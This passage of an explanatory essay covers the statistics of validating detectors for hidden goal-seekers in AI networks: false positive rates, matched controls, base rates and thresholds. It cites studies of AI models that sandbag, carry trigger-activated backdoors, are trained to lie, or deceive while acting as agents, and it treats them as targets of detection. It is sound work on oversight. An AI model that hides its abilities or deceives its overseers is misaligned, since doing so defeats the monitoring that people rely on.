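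Certifying that a mechanism exists also takes much less work than certifying that none does. He and colleagues tested seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of attention heads was enough for a task. Each took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. To certify that no smaller set was enough, they had to rule out every alternative, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs.

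Researchers can confirm an agency detector's alarm by finding one steering mechanism, but to call a trained inference network a true negative, they must show that no part of it steers. The number of possible parts grows very quickly with the size of the parts considered, so researchers can rule out small steering mechanisms but probably not large, distributed ones. At least some negative controls should therefore use hand-written inference, where researchers can verify from the code that nothing steers.

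## How many controls are enough and what an alarm means

A study like the one with the maze twins produces counts of alarms. To apply those counts to an unfamiliar network, researchers need the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless networks that set off the detector. They also need some idea of how common hidden goal-seekers are.

### A separate rate for each type of control

Suppose a detector raises alarms on none of 90 networks with random weights and on five of ten matched inference networks. Its false positive rate is 5% overall but 50% on the inference networks. Anyone testing a Predictor needs the 50% figure, because a Predictor does inference. The overall figure mostly reflects how many random networks the researchers included. If they had included 990, again with no alarms, it would be 0.5%, although the detector would be no better. The 50% figure is a rough estimate,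 with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%.

Medical tests have the same problem. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that studies that recruit patients and controls separately tend to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls. They cite a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated a test's performance threefold. A matched inference network is like a patient who has similar symptoms but a different disease. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* note that such patients may cause false positives, and require authors to describe which other conditions the controls had.

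Difficult controls can greatly change a test's result. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest to detect models that hide their abilities during tests. One team trained two such models and three harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the other team flagged all three decoys and missed one of the two real cases. A single team examined ten models across the trial and final games, which Taylor and colleagues say is too small a sample to estimate error rates.

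### What zero alarms can show

Suppose a detector raises no alarms on n independent controls of one type. If its true false positive rate is f, each control has a probability of 1 − f of raising no alarm, so the probability of no alarms at all is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives a bound of about 14% for 20 controls, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and warns that a trial with no observed side effects doesn't show that a drug has none.

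Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase activates. Microsoft reports a low false positive rate. According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and raised no alarms on 13 harmless models. That is a good result, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 21%.

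Researchers also have to calculate the bound separately for each type of control, much as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to age and gender groups. If 60 controls include ten each of six types and none raises a false alarm, the bound is 5% for that mixture but 26% for each type. A 5% bound for every type takes about 60 networks of each, or 360 in total. Even then, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula for other confidence levels. To be 95% confident in all six bounds at once, researchers can use that formula with the chance of error for each bound reduced from 0.05 to 0.05/6, which raises the requirement to 94 networks of each type.

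Even a good detector, with a true false positive rate of 1%, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 controls without an alarm. Researchers who would accept such a detector should therefore plan a larger study that allows for a few alarms. With 60 controls, a single alarm raises the upper bound on the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

### Counting networks instead of prompts

These formulas assume independent controls, so researchers can't reach 300 by showing 300 mazes to one network. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that researchers can independently assign to a treatment. In the maze study, the treatment is training a network to infer or to plan, so the unit is the trained network. Mazes, prompts and activations only provide repeated measurements of that network.

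Suppose one inference network in five sets off the detector on every maze, and the others never do. A study of one network on 300 mazes has an 80% chance of finding no alarms. Researchers who counted each maze as a control would report an upper bound of 1% on the false alarm rate, when the true rate is 20%. If they tested 20 networks on one maze each, they would have only a 1% chance of finding no alarms. More mazes still help, because they make the verdict on each network more reliable.

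This mistake is common in biology. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed studies that treated parent animals and measured the effects in their offspring. In 46% of the studies, researchers counted measurements as independent when they were not, and only 22% of the studies clearly replicated the right unit.

Copies of one pretrained model may share a quirk that sets off a detector, so a study of language models should use several base models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, and they list as a limitation that all 13 came from two closely related base models. Running the same hand-written sampler 60 times likewise tests only one program.

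Counting the wrong unit can distort a threshold too. Cooney and colleagues found that the code for an earlier lie detector set its 1% false positive threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled from many texts, instead of one average score per text. When they corrected this, the share of lies the detector caught on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

### When goal-seekers are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 1% of networks contain a goal-seeker and the detector catches 90% of those networks. Among 10,000 networks, it will catch 90 of the 100 that contain a goal-seeker, but it will also raise false alarms on some of the other 9,900.

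| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 20% | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |

Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the valves. At a false positive rate of 1%, an alarm is 90 times as likely from a network with a goal-seeker as from one without. This is much stronger evidence than the damp patch, which was only four times as likely if valve A leaked. But the valves started with even odds, and the odds of a goal-seeker start at 1 to 99. If the false positive rate were 50%, as it was for inference networks in the first example, fewer than 2% of alarms would come from networks with a goal-seeker.

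The 1% share is an assumption, and nobody knows the real share. At a false positive rate of 1%, 91% of alarms would be right if one network in ten contained a goal-seeker, but fewer than 1% would be right if one in 10,000 did. A validation study can't measure the real share, because its designers decide how many planners to plant. Pavlou and colleagues point out the same limit in medical studies where the investigator sets the ratio of patients to controls. With 50 planted planners, 50 inference networks and a false positive rate of 5%, about 95% of the alarms in the study would be right, compared with 15% in the table.

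Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson warned that detecting intruders requires a low false alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that it is still unclear how low the rate has to be. For 90% of the agency detector's alarms to be right, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that would take about 3,000 independently trained controls with no false alarms. Training that many may be feasible for small maze networks but is hard to imagine for large language models.

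A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose 1% of systems are goal-seekers, and two detectors each catch 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, a system that sets off both is a goal-seeker 77% of the time. But if both detectors react to iterative search, the same harmless networks may set off both, and the figure could stay near the 15% for a single detector. The best follow-up to an alarm from a probe for internal search is therefore a different kind of test, such as changing the consequences of the system's answer.

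### Fixing the threshold in advance

Most detectors produce a score, and researchers choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. They should choose it using development networks, before they see the scores of the matched controls in the final test. If they set the threshold just above the highest score among 20 matched controls, they will report no false alarms, whatever the detector measures. The next matched network would still have a one in 21 chance, about 5%, of scoring higher. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold from the results makes a test look more accurate than it is, especially in small studies.

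The networks or texts used to set the threshold also matter. Cooney and colleagues set three of their four detectors to raise alarms on 1% of ordinary text. This fixes the threshold in advance, but ordinary text is an easy control, and the false positive rate could be much higher than 1% on harder controls.

### More tests, more false alarms

Testing many layers gives a harmless network many chances to set off an alarm. With 40 layers, a false positive rate of 1% for each and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

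1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

If a test checks 40 layers, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed 40 × 1% = 40%. It may be lower because scores from neighbouring layers are usually related. To guarantee that this chance is at most 5%, researchers can limit each layer's false-alarm rate to 5% / 40 = 0.125%.

A limit as strict as 0.125% requires at least 799 controls. With the 100 random copies used in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, no layer could meet it, however clear its signal. A simpler solution is to treat the whole search as one detector by taking the highest score from any layer, and to do the same for every control. The measured false positive rate then accounts for the search across 40 layers.

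Asking a model many questions has a similar effect. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary language model, 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training. Four of its answers were false confessions, including its answer to whether it had a hidden objective. A detector that raised an alarm after any confession would flag this model.

False alarms are also more likely in longer tasks. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests deception probes on records of AI agents at work and sets their false positive rates per turn. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, an honest agent would set off the probe at least once in 33% of 20-turn tasks.

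### What a higher threshold loses

If inference networks set off the detector, raising the threshold can reduce these false alarms but may also make the detector miss real planners. *AgentDecept* gives an example from deception. Its best probe, for false statements, has an AUROC of 0.979, which means that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one 97.9% of the time. At a false positive rate of 5% it caught all 37 deceptive runs, but at 2% it caught 21 and at 1% only seven.

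The next table shows what would happen if an agency detector had the same rates for whole networks and if 1% of networks contained a goal-seeker.

| False positive rate | Goal-seekers caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 17% |
| 2% | 57% | 22% |
| 1% | 19% | 16% |

Tightening the threshold from 5% to 1% would lose four fifths of the goal-seekers, and the remaining alarms would be no more reliable. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same effect in searches for suspects, where a stricter threshold reduces false matches but missed targets can offset part of the benefit.

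Combining detectors can also mean missing more deceptive runs. *AgentDecept* also tests a detector that raises an alarm when any of three probes does. With the combined false positive rate held at 5%, this detector caught only 74% of a slightly broader set of deceptive runs, probably because each probe then needed a stricter threshold.

### What a study should report

Medical journals have a checklist for studies of this kind, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), which lists 30 items that every report on a diagnostic test should include. The items include the planned sample size, the thresholds chosen in advance, the controls' other conditions, the full counts of results, and confidence intervals. They also include a registration number, because a study registered in advance is harder to report selectively.

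An agency study could follow the same list, using planted planners as the positive control (systems known to have the property). Without them, a detector that never raises an alarm would look perfect. The table uses invented numbers to show how the main results might look with two thresholds fixed in advance.

| Type of network | Networks tested | Alarms at the lower threshold | Alarms at the higher threshold |
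|---|---|---|---|
| Planted planners | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Random weights | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Variational inference | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Sampling, held back from development | 60 | 12 | 3 |

At the lower threshold, the detector catches 90% of the planners but flags 20% of the samplers. At the higher threshold, it flags 5% of the samplers and misses half the planners. If the harmless networks in use resembled the samplers and 1% of all networks contained a goal-seeker, 4% of alarms would be correct at the lower threshold and 9% at the higher one. A laboratory that can investigate alarms with little effort might reasonably prefer the lower threshold. Reporting only the pooled false positive rates, 8% and 2%, would understate the rates for samplers by more than half.

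The report should also give the uncertainty in each rate. Twelve alarms in 60 are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 30%, and 54 detections in 60 with a detection rate as low as 81%. Researchers shouldn't drop networks that the detector can't classify. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting them as errors, which here means a missed detection for a planner and a false alarm for a control.

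The detection rate applies only to goal-seekers that resemble the planted ones. Three of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie (guessing gives 0.5). On models trained to lie, their medians were only 0.50 to 0.65. An agency detector could similarly lose accuracy on goal-seekers that nobody planted. At a false positive rate of 5%, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a goal-seeker from 1% to 0.1% if the detector catches 90% of them, but only to 0.7% if it catches 30%.
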